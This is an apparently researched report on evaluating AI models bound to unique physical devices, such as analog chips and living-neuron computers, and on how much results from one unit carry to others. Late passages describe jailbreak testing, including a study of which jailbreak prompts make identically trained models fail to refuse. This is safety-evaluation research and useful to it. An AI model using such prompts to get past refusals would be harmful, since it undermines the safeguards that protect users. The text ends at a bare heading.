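# Independent evaluation of AI models that exist as unique physical devices

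## What is a device-bound AI model, and what does an evaluator lose without a file?

An AI model is usually a file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. The developer can copy this file to any suitable computer and run the model there. A device-bound model is one whose learned behaviour depends on one particular piece of hardware, so nobody can move it to another machine as a file. Researchers have proposed such hardware mainly because it might use far less energy than digital chips. It would also complicate testing by outsiders, who can currently assume that the model is a file.

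In this report, a unit is one physical device together with what it has learned. A design is the blueprint, manufacturing process and training procedure that a group of units share. Each unit of a device-bound model may need to be evaluated separately, whereas a copyable model is one thing to evaluate, however many machines run it.

### How digital computers separate software from hardware

*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) places the boundary between software and hardware at the instruction set architecture, the specification of every operation a processor can carry out. Programs refer only to that specification, so the same program will run on two processors that differ in speed, size and internal layout, as long as both perform the specified operations correctly. A developer can therefore train a model in one data centre and run it in many others.

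Correctness at that level costs energy. A digital chip represents a number as a string of bits and drives its transistors hard enough to keep every 0 distinct from every 1. Multiplying two n-bit numbers then takes on the order of n² single-bit operations, or roughly 256 for a pair of 16-bit numbers. Hinton, in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a paper of 2022, contrasts this with a method that leaves the arithmetic to physics. Let the activities entering a layer of a neural network be voltages, and let each weight be the conductance of a small component (how easily current flows through it). The current through a component is its conductance times the voltage across it, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up:

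$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

Here V is an input voltage, G is a conductance, and I is the summed current on one output wire. Summing currents this way multiplies a vector by a matrix, the operation that makes up most of the computation in a neural network, and the circuit does it in one step.

Real components are inexact. *RACE-AIMC* (2026), a paper on choosing among imperfect analog chips, lists the main sources of error: imprecision in writing a target conductance to a component, noise in reading it back, and noise in converting between analog and digital signals. Manufacturing flaws vary at random from chip to chip, so each chip has different errors. Engineers can reduce these errors with better components and more correction circuitry. Hinton proposes instead leaving the flaws in place and letting the network learn to compensate for them.

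### Hinton's argument for mortal computation

Hinton argues that computers follow instructions faithfully because their designers once believed that a general-purpose machine could do a task only if someone wrote out exactly what it should do. Deep learning removed that constraint, since a network can learn a task from examples. Designers could therefore tolerate large and unknown variations in each device's wiring and response, and rely on a learning procedure to find weights that make good use of that device's particular properties. These weights are useful only on the device that learned them. Hinton calls the computation mortal because "it dies with the hardware". Ordinary software is immortal in the sense that its content survives the loss of any one machine.

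In return he expects huge savings in the energy used for computing and in the cost of making the hardware. He writes that mortal computation may be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts. His argument is qualitative, and he gives no estimate of the savings for any actual chip.

Some of the energy saving usually credited to mortal computation does not require it. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) points out that digital machines spend much of their power moving weights between memory and processor, and estimates that this traffic uses nearly 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Computing inside the memory avoids the traffic, but a manufacturer can build an in-memory chip and still load it with weights from a common file, accepting some loss of accuracy. Mortal computation adds the freedom to use cheap, variable, low-power components. A developer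 would have to weigh that gain against losing the ability to copy a trained model, because training every unit separately would repeat much of the expense that a digital developer can incur once to serve millions of users.

Hinton says all this depends on finding a learning procedure that runs efficiently in hardware whose precise details are unknown. Backpropagation, the standard procedure, works out each weight's share of an error by tracing the computation backwards, which requires an exact description of the forward computation. A chip with unknown flaws has no such description. The fallback is to perturb weights at random and keep the changes that help. But when millions of weights change at once, the effect of any single change is very hard to see, and Hinton concludes that such methods cannot compete with backpropagation in large networks.

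Hinton's own candidate is the Forward-Forward algorithm, which runs the network forwards twice, once on real data and once on false data. Each layer has a score, such as the sum of its squared activities, and the algorithm adjusts that layer's weights to raise the score for real data and lower it for false data. Adjusting one layer does not require knowing what happens in the others, so an unknown distortion between layers does not block learning. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with four hidden layers reached 1.36 per cent error after 60 passes through the training data. Backpropagation gets a similar result in about 20 passes. The networks tested had a few million connections at most, and Hinton leaves open how well the method scales.

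*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes two other candidates, equilibrium propagation and coupled learning. In both, a circuit settles twice, first freely and then with its outputs pushed towards the right answer. Each weight changes according to the difference in squared voltage across its own component between the two states, and the update can be reliable even if the components are flawed. No published result appears to show any of these procedures training a model of frontier size, so we don't yet know whether Hinton's condition can be met for the models that evaluators worry about most.

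Some of what one device has learned can be passed to another. Hinton suggests distillation, in which a new device learns to reproduce the old one's outputs, including the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. Those probabilities carry information about how the old device generalises. He describes the transfer as approximate, so the new device would behave similarly, but an evaluator could not assume that a finding about one holds for the other.

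### Three cases

People use "mortal computation" for several arrangements that look quite different from an evaluator's position. Three of them matter here.

In the simplest arrangement, a developer trains a network in software, keeps the file, and programs the same weights onto many imperfect chips. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025), for example, reports tests of one network on five randomly selected chips. The chips deviate from the file and from each other, but an evaluator can still examine the file and treat each chip as a more or less faithful copy of it. Ulmann and colleagues already call this mortal computation, because simply copying a network's weights from one chip to the next reduces its accuracy. They conclude that the model needs training, or at least fine-tuning, on the system that will run it, but doing that creates a different arrangement.

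Units trained separately on their own hardware are device-bound in the full sense. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design study for an analog chip, describes one way to do this, called chip-in-the-loop training. The forward pass runs on the physical chip, the system measures the error there, and a controller adjusts the conductances in response. Because the errors come from the real hardware, the weights come to compensate for its fixed flaws, such as offsets and stray current paths. A technician could still measure and record every conductance, but the list would be of little use because it would contain the corrections for one chip's flaws without the flaws themselves. On another chip, the same values would compute something different. The size of the difference depends on how much the training relied on the original chip's flaws, so models can be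 more or less device-bound. A chip that started from a common file and was lightly fine-tuned would be close to the copied-weights arrangement.

Units may also keep learning in use, and the date of a test then matters as well as the serial number. *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"* (Jaeger, 2020) anticipated this by contrasting digital chips, which come in functionally identical copies, with hardware that might need individual training and would then have an individual history of use. A model is bound to its device when it learns in a physical medium that nobody can read out and reproduce exactly. Continued learning alone does not bind it, because a digital chip that updates its weights as it runs still holds them as bits, which a developer can save at any moment if the chip is built to allow it.

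From here on, "device-bound" refers to units trained separately and units that keep learning. Chips programmed from a common file are a useful comparison because most existing measurements come from them.

### What exists in 2026

Kleiner wrote in 2024 that all contemporary AI is immortal computation, meaning that it is not bound to a particular device. This is still true of frontier models, the large general-purpose models that the leading companies sell.

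Most existing analog devices are laboratory chips that run small tasks. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a survey of physical neural computing, covers photonic devices that compute with light, molecular classifiers and electronic in-memory accelerators. It warns that comparisons across such different technologies lack rigour without shared datasets, reference tasks and rules for reporting energy use. An outside evaluator would therefore have no agreed way to measure even ordinary performance.

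Computers built on living neurons come closest to a device-bound product that a customer can buy. Cortical Labs, an Australian company, sells the CL1, a machine in which lab-grown human neurons live on a silicon chip, and also offers access to such machines through the cloud. According to TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers*, software sends the neurons electrical signals that represent a simulated environment, reads their responses, and returns feedback to which the cells can adapt, so the CL1 keeps learning in use. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* that the National University of Singapore, the data-centre operator DayOne and Cortical Labs had switched on a rack of 20 units in Singapore. The partners plan installations of 120 units in Melbourne and up to 1,000 in Singapore.

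Little is publicly known about these machines. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports that nobody has published benchmarks for the rack, and that the neurons last about six months before the operator must replace them. It gives a figure of about 800,000 neurons per unit, while TechSpot gives around 200,000. The tasks on record are modest, such as playing the video games Pong and Doom. The six-month lifespan still constrains testing, because a slow evaluation could use up much of the period in which its result applies.

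Researchers in this field already treat differences among cell cultures as a problem. *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025), an overview of computing with small clusters of brain tissue, lists the lack of reproducibility between clusters as an issue that needs deeper research. *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (2026) calls on laboratories to release their raw recordings and stimulation protocols and to report results across several distinct cultures. These measures are meant more to improve the science than to allow independent testing, but a third-party evaluator would need the same things.

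### Evaluation, audit and certification

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation, verification and auditing in ways that suit devices as well as files. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that operate them. Verification is narrower and means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated amount of training computation. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An audit may include tests of a model, but it can also cover how the company trains, stores and releases its models. Evaluation is third-party when the evaluator is independent of the developer.

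Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, a unit or a process meets a standard. Other people act on it without repeating the assessment. The certifier of a device-bound model has to say whether the certificate covers one unit, a batch or the whole design, whereas it makes little practical difference whether a certificate for a copyable model refers to the model or to a particular copy.

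What evaluators can conclude depends on what they can see. With black-box access, they choose inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect the internals, which in a digital model are the weights and the activities inside the network. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) follows a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues in adding "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation of the training data and the development process. A digital model's file contains the exact weights, but on an analog device evaluators have to probe conductances, which gives noisy measurements. Stray effects that no probe was built to reach may also shape the device's behaviour.

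### Existing work on evaluating such devices

No published work seems to focus on third-party evaluation of device-bound units. Four searches of a preprint server and one of the wider web found none, but this is modest evidence because a relevant study could exist in another field under another name.

The closest work, by Kashif and colleagues, is about neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips that imitate the brain's sparse, event-driven signalling and in some cases learn as they run. They argue that AI regulation relies on assumptions that don't hold for these chips: that the amount of computation indicates risk, that weights stay fixed during inspection, and that training ends before use begins. They say neuromorphic systems resist black-box, white-box and outside-the-box audits because microscopic differences in weights can change how a whole network behaves, and the weights keep changing.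 They conclude that such systems are harder to freeze, replicate or inspect.

The conclusion is plausible for analog chips that learn in use, but the paper's evidence for it is slight. Its one detailed example is IBM's NorthPole chip, which engineers used to run a language model with three billion weights across 16 cards. The example supports the paper's point about measuring computation, because the chip produced far more text per unit of energy than a standard graphics processor. It is not evidence about frozen or unrepeatable behaviour, because the model came from an ordinary set of digital weights. The categories "neuromorphic" and "device-bound" overlap only partly, and the paper's argument about audits applies mainly to systems that are both.

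Its most practical proposal is for chips that can flag each change a learning rule makes to a weight. Dividing the number of flags over a period by the total number of weights gives a weight-change ratio. A low, steady ratio would indicate a nearly frozen model, and a sudden jump would point to fresh learning or tampering. This would help an evaluator judge whether an old test result still holds, without anyone exporting the weights. The ratio would not reveal what the unit had learned, and a change in a few important weights could matter more than a change in many idle ones. The evaluator would also have to trust the chip's count.

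An evaluator could borrow from engineers' work on narrower problems. The method in *RACE-AIMC* tests several analog chips in advance, selects one, and computes a statistical guarantee on how often that chip's accepted answers will be wrong. This is close to certifying an individual unit, except that the party that will use the chip does the testing. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) is part of a line of research that seeks to prove mathematically how an analog network behaves across a range of manufacturing variation. Such proofs concern a design, and they hold for a real chip only if its flaws fall within the range the engineers assumed.

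### What a file gives an evaluator

Outside evaluation of digital models draws on five conveniences so ordinary that evaluators seldom remark on them.

- Every copy of the file has the same weights, so a finding about one copy applies to the others under the same settings.
- Evaluators can run many copies in parallel and finish in a day what would take a single machine months.
- They can reload the file and return the model to its starting state after any test.
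- They can retrain, damage or dismantle a copy to see what it does under stress, and lose nothing, because the original remains.
- They can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and so check that the model in use is the one they tested.

The last of these already matters for policy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries that evaluate each other's models should confirm that the code and weights being evaluated are the same as those deployed. That check requires weights that a computer can compare exactly.

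The losses differ among the three cases. With chips programmed from a common file, an evaluator keeps all five conveniences for the file, but a hash shows only what the developer meant to write on a chip, not what the chip now computes. A separately trained unit has no exact copies, so an evaluator cannot run copies in parallel or spare one for destructive tests. The evaluator can at least repeat a test on the unit, because it stays much the same from day to day apart from the slow drift of its components. With a unit that learns in use, an evaluator may not be able to repeat even a single test, because the unit can learn from being tested.

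## How differently do devices of the same design behave?

Chips that carry the same small network can score within a point or two of each other and still give different answers to some inputs. The differences grow much larger when a developer tunes parameters to one device and then moves them to another. Most of the evidence comes from small analog networks, and much of it from simulation. No one appears to have compared several physical units that each run a large model. The closest evidence for that case comes from digital models that researchers trained many times.

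An analog device also varies from one run to the next, because electrical noise can change its answer even when the input stays the same. Between-unit variation is the difference between devices that remains after averaging each device's repeated runs. It comes mainly from manufacturing flaws, which stay with the device. *RACE-AIMC* points out that real chips do not get a new set of errors for every run, although some simulations work that way. Repeated runs therefore measure one chip more precisely, but they do not show how another chip's flaws would change the answers.

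### The same network on five chips

*An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* reports the clearest measurements. Engineers at the University of Edinburgh trained a network in software to recognise which of four directions an arrow points in, using images of eight by eight black or white pixels. The network has 12 neurons in its first layer and four in its second. The engineers then built its weights into the chip's layout as capacitors of different sizes, so every chip carried the same network. They made ten chips, picked five at random, and ran the full test set of 4,078 images ten times on each.

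The software network classified 98.65 per cent of the images correctly. The five chips' average scores were 0.84 to 2.18 percentage points lower, or about 97.8 per cent for the best chip and 96.5 per cent for the worst. Scores from repeated runs on any one chip had a standard deviation below 0.14 points, or about six images, whereas the best and worst chips differed by about 55 images. Ten runs on a single chip would therefore have been a poor guide to the other chips' scores, even though they would have measured that chip precisely.

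The engineers had expected to lose 0.39 points on every chip, because building the capacitors from small standard pieces meant rounding each weight. They attribute the variation between chips to manufacturing. The paper also reports an average deviation from software of 2.7 per cent, which is inconsistent with its chip-by-chip results.

The chips differed more when their power ran down. Each draws energy from a storage capacitor, which the engineers recharged before every image in the accuracy test. In a separate test on four images, they stopped recharging it and counted how many operations each chip completed before its error rate passed 5 per cent. Two chips lasted for 70 to 100 operations, and the other three for up to 500. An evaluator who tested only at full power would have seen accuracy differ by little more than a percentage point and missed a fivefold difference in how long the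 chips kept working.

### Why similar scores can hide different answers

Across all five chips and all ten runs, 90.3 per cent of the images always received the same answer as in software. The other 9.7 per cent, or roughly 396 images, received a different answer at least once. These changes came from both noise within chips and differences between chips, which the pooled figure doesn't separate.

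That share is much larger than the loss in any chip's score. One reason is that answers can change for different images on different runs, so the list of affected images grows while the score for each run stays about the same. A changed answer can also happen to correct one of the software network's mistakes, which raises the score.

The same arithmetic applies to any two devices. Suppose they have error rates e₁ and e₂, and let D be the share of inputs to which they give different answers. Then

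$$|e_1 - e_2| \le D \le e_1 + e_2$$

D is smallest when one device fails on every input the other fails on and gives the same wrong answers, and largest when the two never fail on the same input. For the best and worst Edinburgh chips, D could be anywhere from about 55 images to about 230, and an evaluator cannot narrow that range from their scores alone. To find out how alike two devices are, the evaluator has to compare their answers on each input.

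Each neuron on the chip compares two voltages and outputs a 1 if the first is higher. Flaws in the chip shift these voltages, and the difference between them was on average about 18 millivolts away from its predicted value. Such a shift changes the output only if the two voltages were already close. In 89 per cent of the cases where a neuron gave a wrong output, the predicted difference was below 30 millivolts. In the second layer, which gives the final answer, most differences were above 100 millivolts, and the engineers attribute the network's robustness to these larger differences.

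Bashir, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks*, analyse the same effect in simulated chips that compute with pairs of photons. One of their tasks is to tell genuine banknotes from forged ones. Let m be the margin for a given banknote, meaning the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class on a flawless chip. A real chip's flaws shift this margin by some amount δ, and the predicted class changes exactly when m and m + δ have opposite signs. If the shifts across chips follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s, the chance that a randomly chosen chip changes the answer is

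$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to about 16 per cent when the margin equals the typical shift, about 2 per cent when it is twice as large, and about 0.1 per cent when it is three times as large. Bashir and colleagues use the formula as a reference curve, and in their simulations too the answers changed more often where margins were small.

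For chips programmed from a common file, an evaluator could use the file to find inputs with small margins and test those most heavily. The choice of test questions matters a great deal, because easy questions would make the chips look nearly identical. Prompts written to get past a model's refusals may well lie close to a threshold, because their writers adjust them until the model only just complies. Different units could respond differently to those prompts.

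The photonic simulations also show that chips can differ greatly inside and still give the same answers. At one high level of manufacturing variation, the chips' optical circuits matched the intended circuit with an average fidelity of only 58.7 per cent, where 100 per cent is a perfect match, but the chips still classified 98.1 per cent of banknotes correctly on average. An evaluator with white-box access might therefore find large differences that don't affect this task but could affect another.

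Averages over chips can similarly hide large differences between training methods in how well their worst chips perform. At the same level of variation, two of the methods that Bashir and colleagues compared differed by 1.1 points in mean accuracy, but the gap was 10.6 points for the chip at the 5th percentile, which does worse than about 95 per cent of the others.

### Moving learned parameters to another device

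Each network so far was meant to run on any chip of its design, but the results change when training takes account of one particular device. In *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024) simulated a network for recognising handwritten digits whose final layer runs on light. That layer multiplies a vector by a matrix using a mesh of interferometers, components that split and recombine two beams. Manufacturing errors change how each interferometer splits the light and the phase at which the beams meet.

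Parameters trained in ordinary software scored 97.4 per cent on a flawless simulated device and 69.1 per cent on a flawed one. The researchers then tried dual-adaptive training, an existing method that passes data through the flawed device during training and learns a digital model of its errors. This raised accuracy on that device to 92.3 per cent. When they moved the same parameters to other devices with the same amount of random error, accuracy fell to 58.6 per cent. This is about ten points below the score of the software-trained parameters on a flawed device, so fitting the network to one device seems to have made it less accurate on others.

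Bashir and colleagues offer an explanation, which they derive for small flaws. Let ℓ₀ be the average squared error on flawed chips when the parameters are exactly right for a flawless one. Let f be the fraction of this error that a developer can remove by adjusting the parameters to suit one chip. After the adjustment, the expected errors are

$$\ell_{\text{own}} \approx (1-f)\,\ell_0 \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{other}} \approx (1+f)\,\ell_0$$

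An adjustment fitted to one chip adds error on another chip whose flaws are unrelated, about as much as it removed on the first. If the fit is perfect, f equals 1 and the squared error on other chips is double what it would be without any adjustment.

They checked this on 1,000 simulated chips not used in training. The prediction held within the margin of error at moderate variation. At four times that variation, the gap between a chip's own error and the error on others was only 72 per cent of the predicted size, as expected from a theory of small flaws. The theory covers errors in the circuit's output, and a classification can be correct despite such errors. With little variation, parameters fitted to one chip classified more than 99.5 per cent of banknotes correctly on the others. At the highest level of variation, they scored at least 99.9 per cent on their own chip and 67.9 per cent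 on the others.

Developers can train for robustness instead. Xu and colleagues' method, sharpness-aware training, penalises parameters for which a small change would cause a large rise in error. It minimises

$$L_1 = L + \alpha \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Theta} \right\rVert$$

where L is the ordinary training error, Θ stands for the device's adjustable settings, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Another device's flaws have much the same effect as small changes to the settings, so parameters that tolerate one should tolerate the other. The researchers combined this with training on the device. Accuracy was 96.1 per cent on the original device and 95.2 per cent on others with the same level of error. Bashir and colleagues take a more direct approach and train one set of parameters on many simulated chips at once, drawing new chips at each step. At the highest variation this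 kept accuracy on unseen chips at 93.7 per cent.

The two papers give different impressions of whether robustness reduces performance. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the robust parameters did better than dual-adaptive training even on the device used for training. In Bashir and colleagues' simulation, parameters fitted to one chip reproduced the intended circuit on that chip with a relative error of about one in a million, while parameters shared across chips had an average relative error of 8.5 per cent at a fairly low level of variation. A developer who needs high precision may therefore prefer to fit each device separately, which would make settings differ more between units. An evaluator who knows only the hardware design cannot tell which approach the developer chose.

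These transfer results all come from simulation. *Physical neural networks using sharpness-aware training* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the sharpness-aware work, also finds in simulation that parameters trained on a device degrade more when moved to another device than parameters trained in software. A simulation can include only the flaws researchers thought to model, and chips from the same wafer may share flaws that a simulation draws independently for each chip. Bashir and colleagues tested one such case and found that their method lost some of its advantage when it assumed the wrong correlations between errors.

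### Temperature and alignment

In their 2024 paper, Xu and colleagues made physical measurements of single devices in changing conditions. One device was a silicon chip with microrings, tiny loops that let through more or less light depending on their temperature. The researchers measured how one ring responded to its heating current and assumed that the others responded the same way, though they did not. They trained a digit classifier in software using that one response for every ring, then loaded the resulting currents onto the chip.

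Accuracy with standard training should have been 98 per cent, but on the real chip at 22°C it was 80 per cent. When the researchers varied the temperature between 21°C and 23°C, accuracy fell as low as 7 per cent, which is worse than guessing among ten digits. Sharpness-aware training gave 97 per cent at 22°C, and accuracy stayed high across that range. When the researchers removed the temperature controller and ran the chip in a room at 20°C, accuracy was 52 per cent with standard training and 91 per cent with sharpness-aware training.

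A second device used a display and a light modulator that had to be aligned. A one-degree rotation between them reduced accuracy from 98 to 43 per cent with standard training, but made no difference with sharpness-aware training. A one-pixel shift reduced accuracy with standard training to 36 per cent.

Neither experiment compared two units, but both are relevant to how such a comparison should be done. Two identical devices could give very different results because one laboratory is a degree warmer, or because a technician mounted one device slightly askew. A comparison would need to hold such conditions fixed or record them. The effect of these conditions also depends on training, so a tolerance measured on one network may not apply to another network on the same chip.

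### Language models on analog chips

Engineers have begun to run language models on analog hardware, but most published results compare a chip with software rather than with other chips. Mackin, Rasch and colleagues programmed 7.1 million weights into 28.3 million memory devices on one chip in *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, the largest physical demonstration of a complete language model among the work covered here. The chip's average accuracy on seven language-understanding tasks was 1.8 per cent below that of the digital version. This loss is close to those on the far smaller Edinburgh chips, but results from one chip cannot show how much a second would differ.

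A result from several chips does not necessarily compare them. The review *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips* describes a speech-recognition network whose 45 million weights were divided among five analog chips, so the chips together made up a single unit.

For bigger models, the evidence is about types of hardware rather than individual devices. *MEGATRON* (2026) presents a chip that holds 2 million parameters. Its designers simulated a language model of 135 million parameters with the noise they had characterised in the chip's memory, and found no significant loss of accuracy on three benchmarks. However, *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) explains that language models not adapted to analog hardware cannot match even a digital model reduced to 4-bit precision, because of noise and the limited precision of inputs and outputs.

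*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports the accuracy of several language models under the errors of two kinds of analog memory, one day after programming. Unmodified models did little better than guessing in most settings. The paper's correction method raised accuracy by 28.1 percentage points on average. With 6-bit or 8-bit converters, it brought two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to within 4 points of their digital accuracy, but models with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters kept larger gaps. Larger models may therefore lose less accuracy to hardware errors. If so, a large model's scores might vary less between chips than a small model's. The comparison is limited because the models come from different families, so they differ in more than size.

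Even very close scores on multiple-choice benchmarks would not show how similarly two units write. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small hardware error can change which one the model picks, and everything after that point may differ. Such a change has thousands of chances to occur in a long piece of reasoning, but only one in a single-answer test.

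Training large models on analog hardware is further off. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues report in *Making Analog Training Scale* (2026) that most studies of training on analog hardware involve at most a few million parameters. Their own simulations, calibrated to measurements of real memory devices, reach about 123 million. So there is not yet a population of large, separately trained analog units to compare.

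### Units that learn separately

Training each unit on its own hardware can remove much of the difference in average scores. Jin and Chaffey (2026), in *The Reciprocal tau-Cell*, simulated a circuit of about 600 transistors that learns to identify three species of iris from measurements of the flower. They first trained the network in software and copied its weights into simulated circuits with random mismatches between transistors. With a mismatch of 1.3 millivolts, roughly what the manufacturing process should produce, the copies classified 93.3 per cent of the test flowers correctly. At 5 millivolts, representing smaller transistors, the median copy scored 76.7 per cent and the worst 53 per cent. When the four worst circuits continued learning on their own hardware, their accuracy rose from 53–63 per cent to 88–96 per cent.

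In *Hardware-conscious Software Training for Deep Neural Network Inference Accelerator Chips*, Gao and Ohsawa also recovered lost accuracy, but with a different method. They trained a separate network in software for each of ten simulated chips, giving the training program that chip's particular voltage errors. Both papers use the same set of 150 flowers. Jin and Chaffey's test set has only 30, so one flower changes the accuracy by more than three percentage points. Both papers report only accuracy, so they don't show whether circuits that recovered to the same score also make the same mistakes.

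The best-known physical example dates from the mid-1990s, when Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the circuit, which had to tell a slow electrical signal from one ten times faster. A computer generated random configurations, loaded each one onto the real chip, and bred new configurations from those that worked best. After several thousand generations the circuit worked perfectly, although it used only a small corner of the chip and had no clock.

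Thompson found that some cells affected the result even though no wire connected them to the output. The evolved circuit evidently relied on physical effects that a circuit diagram leaves out. The configuration was a digital file that he could copy exactly, but when he loaded it into another area of the same chip, it performed about 7 per cent worse. Further evolution there restored its performance. Thompson's result comes from one circuit with one simple task, so it shows that learning can depend on unmodelled physical effects, but not how often it does.

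Digital models provide larger samples. A developer can train the same network repeatedly on the same data and change only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen used this method to fine-tune BERT, a Google language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. Their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on pairs in which the subject and object had changed places, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

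The standard test had few examples that would separate a model that had learned grammar from one that only checked whether the two sentences shared the same words. Either approach scored well, and the seed influenced which one a model learned. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described the same pattern in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained eye disease detection models that differed only in seed. The models did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

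More recent work on training from scratch is somewhat reassuring. For *PolyPythias* (2025), Oskar van der Wal and colleagues trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new random seeds for each size. Training followed a very similar course in most runs, but a few were outliers. If device-bound units behaved like this, most would resemble one another, but an evaluator who tested only a handful could easily miss the occasional outlier.

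Random seeds are an imperfect stand-in for physical devices. They vary the starting point but not the hardware, and separately trained devices would also have different flaws, which could increase the variation. But a developer could remove the differences that seeds cause by starting every device from the same weights and showing it the same examples in the same order. None of these three studies measured whether models refuse dangerous requests or deceive their users. The BERT result is still a reason for caution in safety testing, because the models differed most on inputs unlike those in the standard test, and attempts to misuse a model often involve such inputs.

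### Living neural cultures

Networks of living neurons differ in how they grow as well as in what they learn. For *An extremely rich repertoire of bursting patterns during the development of cortical cultures* (2006), Daniel Wagenaar, Jerome Pine and Steve Potter recorded 58 cultures of rat brain cells during the first five weeks of growth. Nearly all developed bursts of activity in which many neurons fired together. The interval between bursts ranged from 1 to 300 seconds, and the patterns kept changing throughout.

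The researchers created some of this variety deliberately by growing the cultures at different densities. But patterns also varied considerably between preparations, the batches of cells that a laboratory extracts and plates together. The researchers therefore advise using several preparations in any study, not just several cultures from one. An evaluator could find five units grown from the same batch more alike than five from different batches.

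The study measured the cultures' spontaneous activity without giving them a task. Similarity in rhythm might not predict whether two cultures learn to play Pong equally well. No benchmarks have been published for the rack of living-neuron computers in Singapore, so there is little basis for estimating how much its 20 units differ in ways a customer would notice.

### Digital models also vary with their hardware

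A copyable model does not always give identical answers either. Computers round the result of each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. The order depends on the type and number of processors and on how many requests the system handles at once. Most of these differences have no visible effect, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

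For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a language model with 235 billion parameters. The model was set to always pick the most likely next token, yet he received 80 different responses, all beginning with the same 102 tokens. Jiayi Yuan and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that changing the type or number of processors, or the number of requests handled together, shifted one reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9 percentage points.

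Digital variation is therefore large enough that an evaluator comparing analog units should measure it too, or risk blaming the analog hardware for differences that a digital system would also show. Engineers can remove digital variation by changing the software, but no software change would give two analog chips the same flaws. When He rewrote the arithmetic routines so that the order of operations no longer depended on other requests, all 1,000 responses were identical, though the system ran more slowly.

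## When do results from one unit say something about the others?

A result from one unit applies to the others to the extent that the behaviour comes from the design, training data and training procedure they all share. It applies less well when the behaviour depends on that unit's manufacturing flaws, chance events in its training, or what it has learned in use. An evaluator can rarely trace a single answer to one of these causes, but can estimate how much they matter overall by comparing test results from several units.

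### How much do shared data and training determine?

Nobody has measured how well results from one large device-bound model apply to others, but *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured this for small digital models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The researchers started with pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. They pretrained three models, from different random seeds, on each of 25 datasets. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models of a billion parameters each. Finally, they tried about 3,200 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on every model and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

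Models that shared a pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 between their prompt-by-prompt failure rates, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models trained on different data. Which prompts a model failed on therefore depended mainly on its pretraining run. Its overall failure rate depended more on the data, which accounted for 49 per cent of the variance between models, compared with 32 per cent for the pretraining run and 19 per cent for the order of the safety examples, though the margins of error are wide.

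Chips that start from the same file and receive light fine-tuning roughly resemble models that share a pretraining run, while separately trained chips resemble models from separate runs. If hardware behaves like these models, testing one separately trained unit would give a fair estimate of how often the others fail, but a less reliable indication of which inputs make them fail.

Much would still carry over from one unit to another. The most effective tenth of attack prompts on one model worked 93 per cent as often on a model from another run. But the most effective type of attack was the same in only 27 per cent of pairs of models from different runs, compared with 67 per cent of pairs from the same run. A developer who fixed the worst weakness found in one unit might therefore leave a different one unfixed in another.

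Starting every unit from the same weights and showing it the same examples in the same order may do little to make separately trained units alike. Chang and colleagues tried the digital equivalent by repeating one pretraining run twice from its original seed, so that only the computers, the software and small rounding differences could vary. Models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other, not much above the 0.814 for runs from different seeds on that data. Tiny differences evidently grow during training, and analog flaws are usually larger than rounding errors.

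The models in this study were small and came from one family, and none ran on flawed hardware. The automated judge also counted too many responses as failures, although human labels for four of the models showed the same pattern.

### Exchangeability

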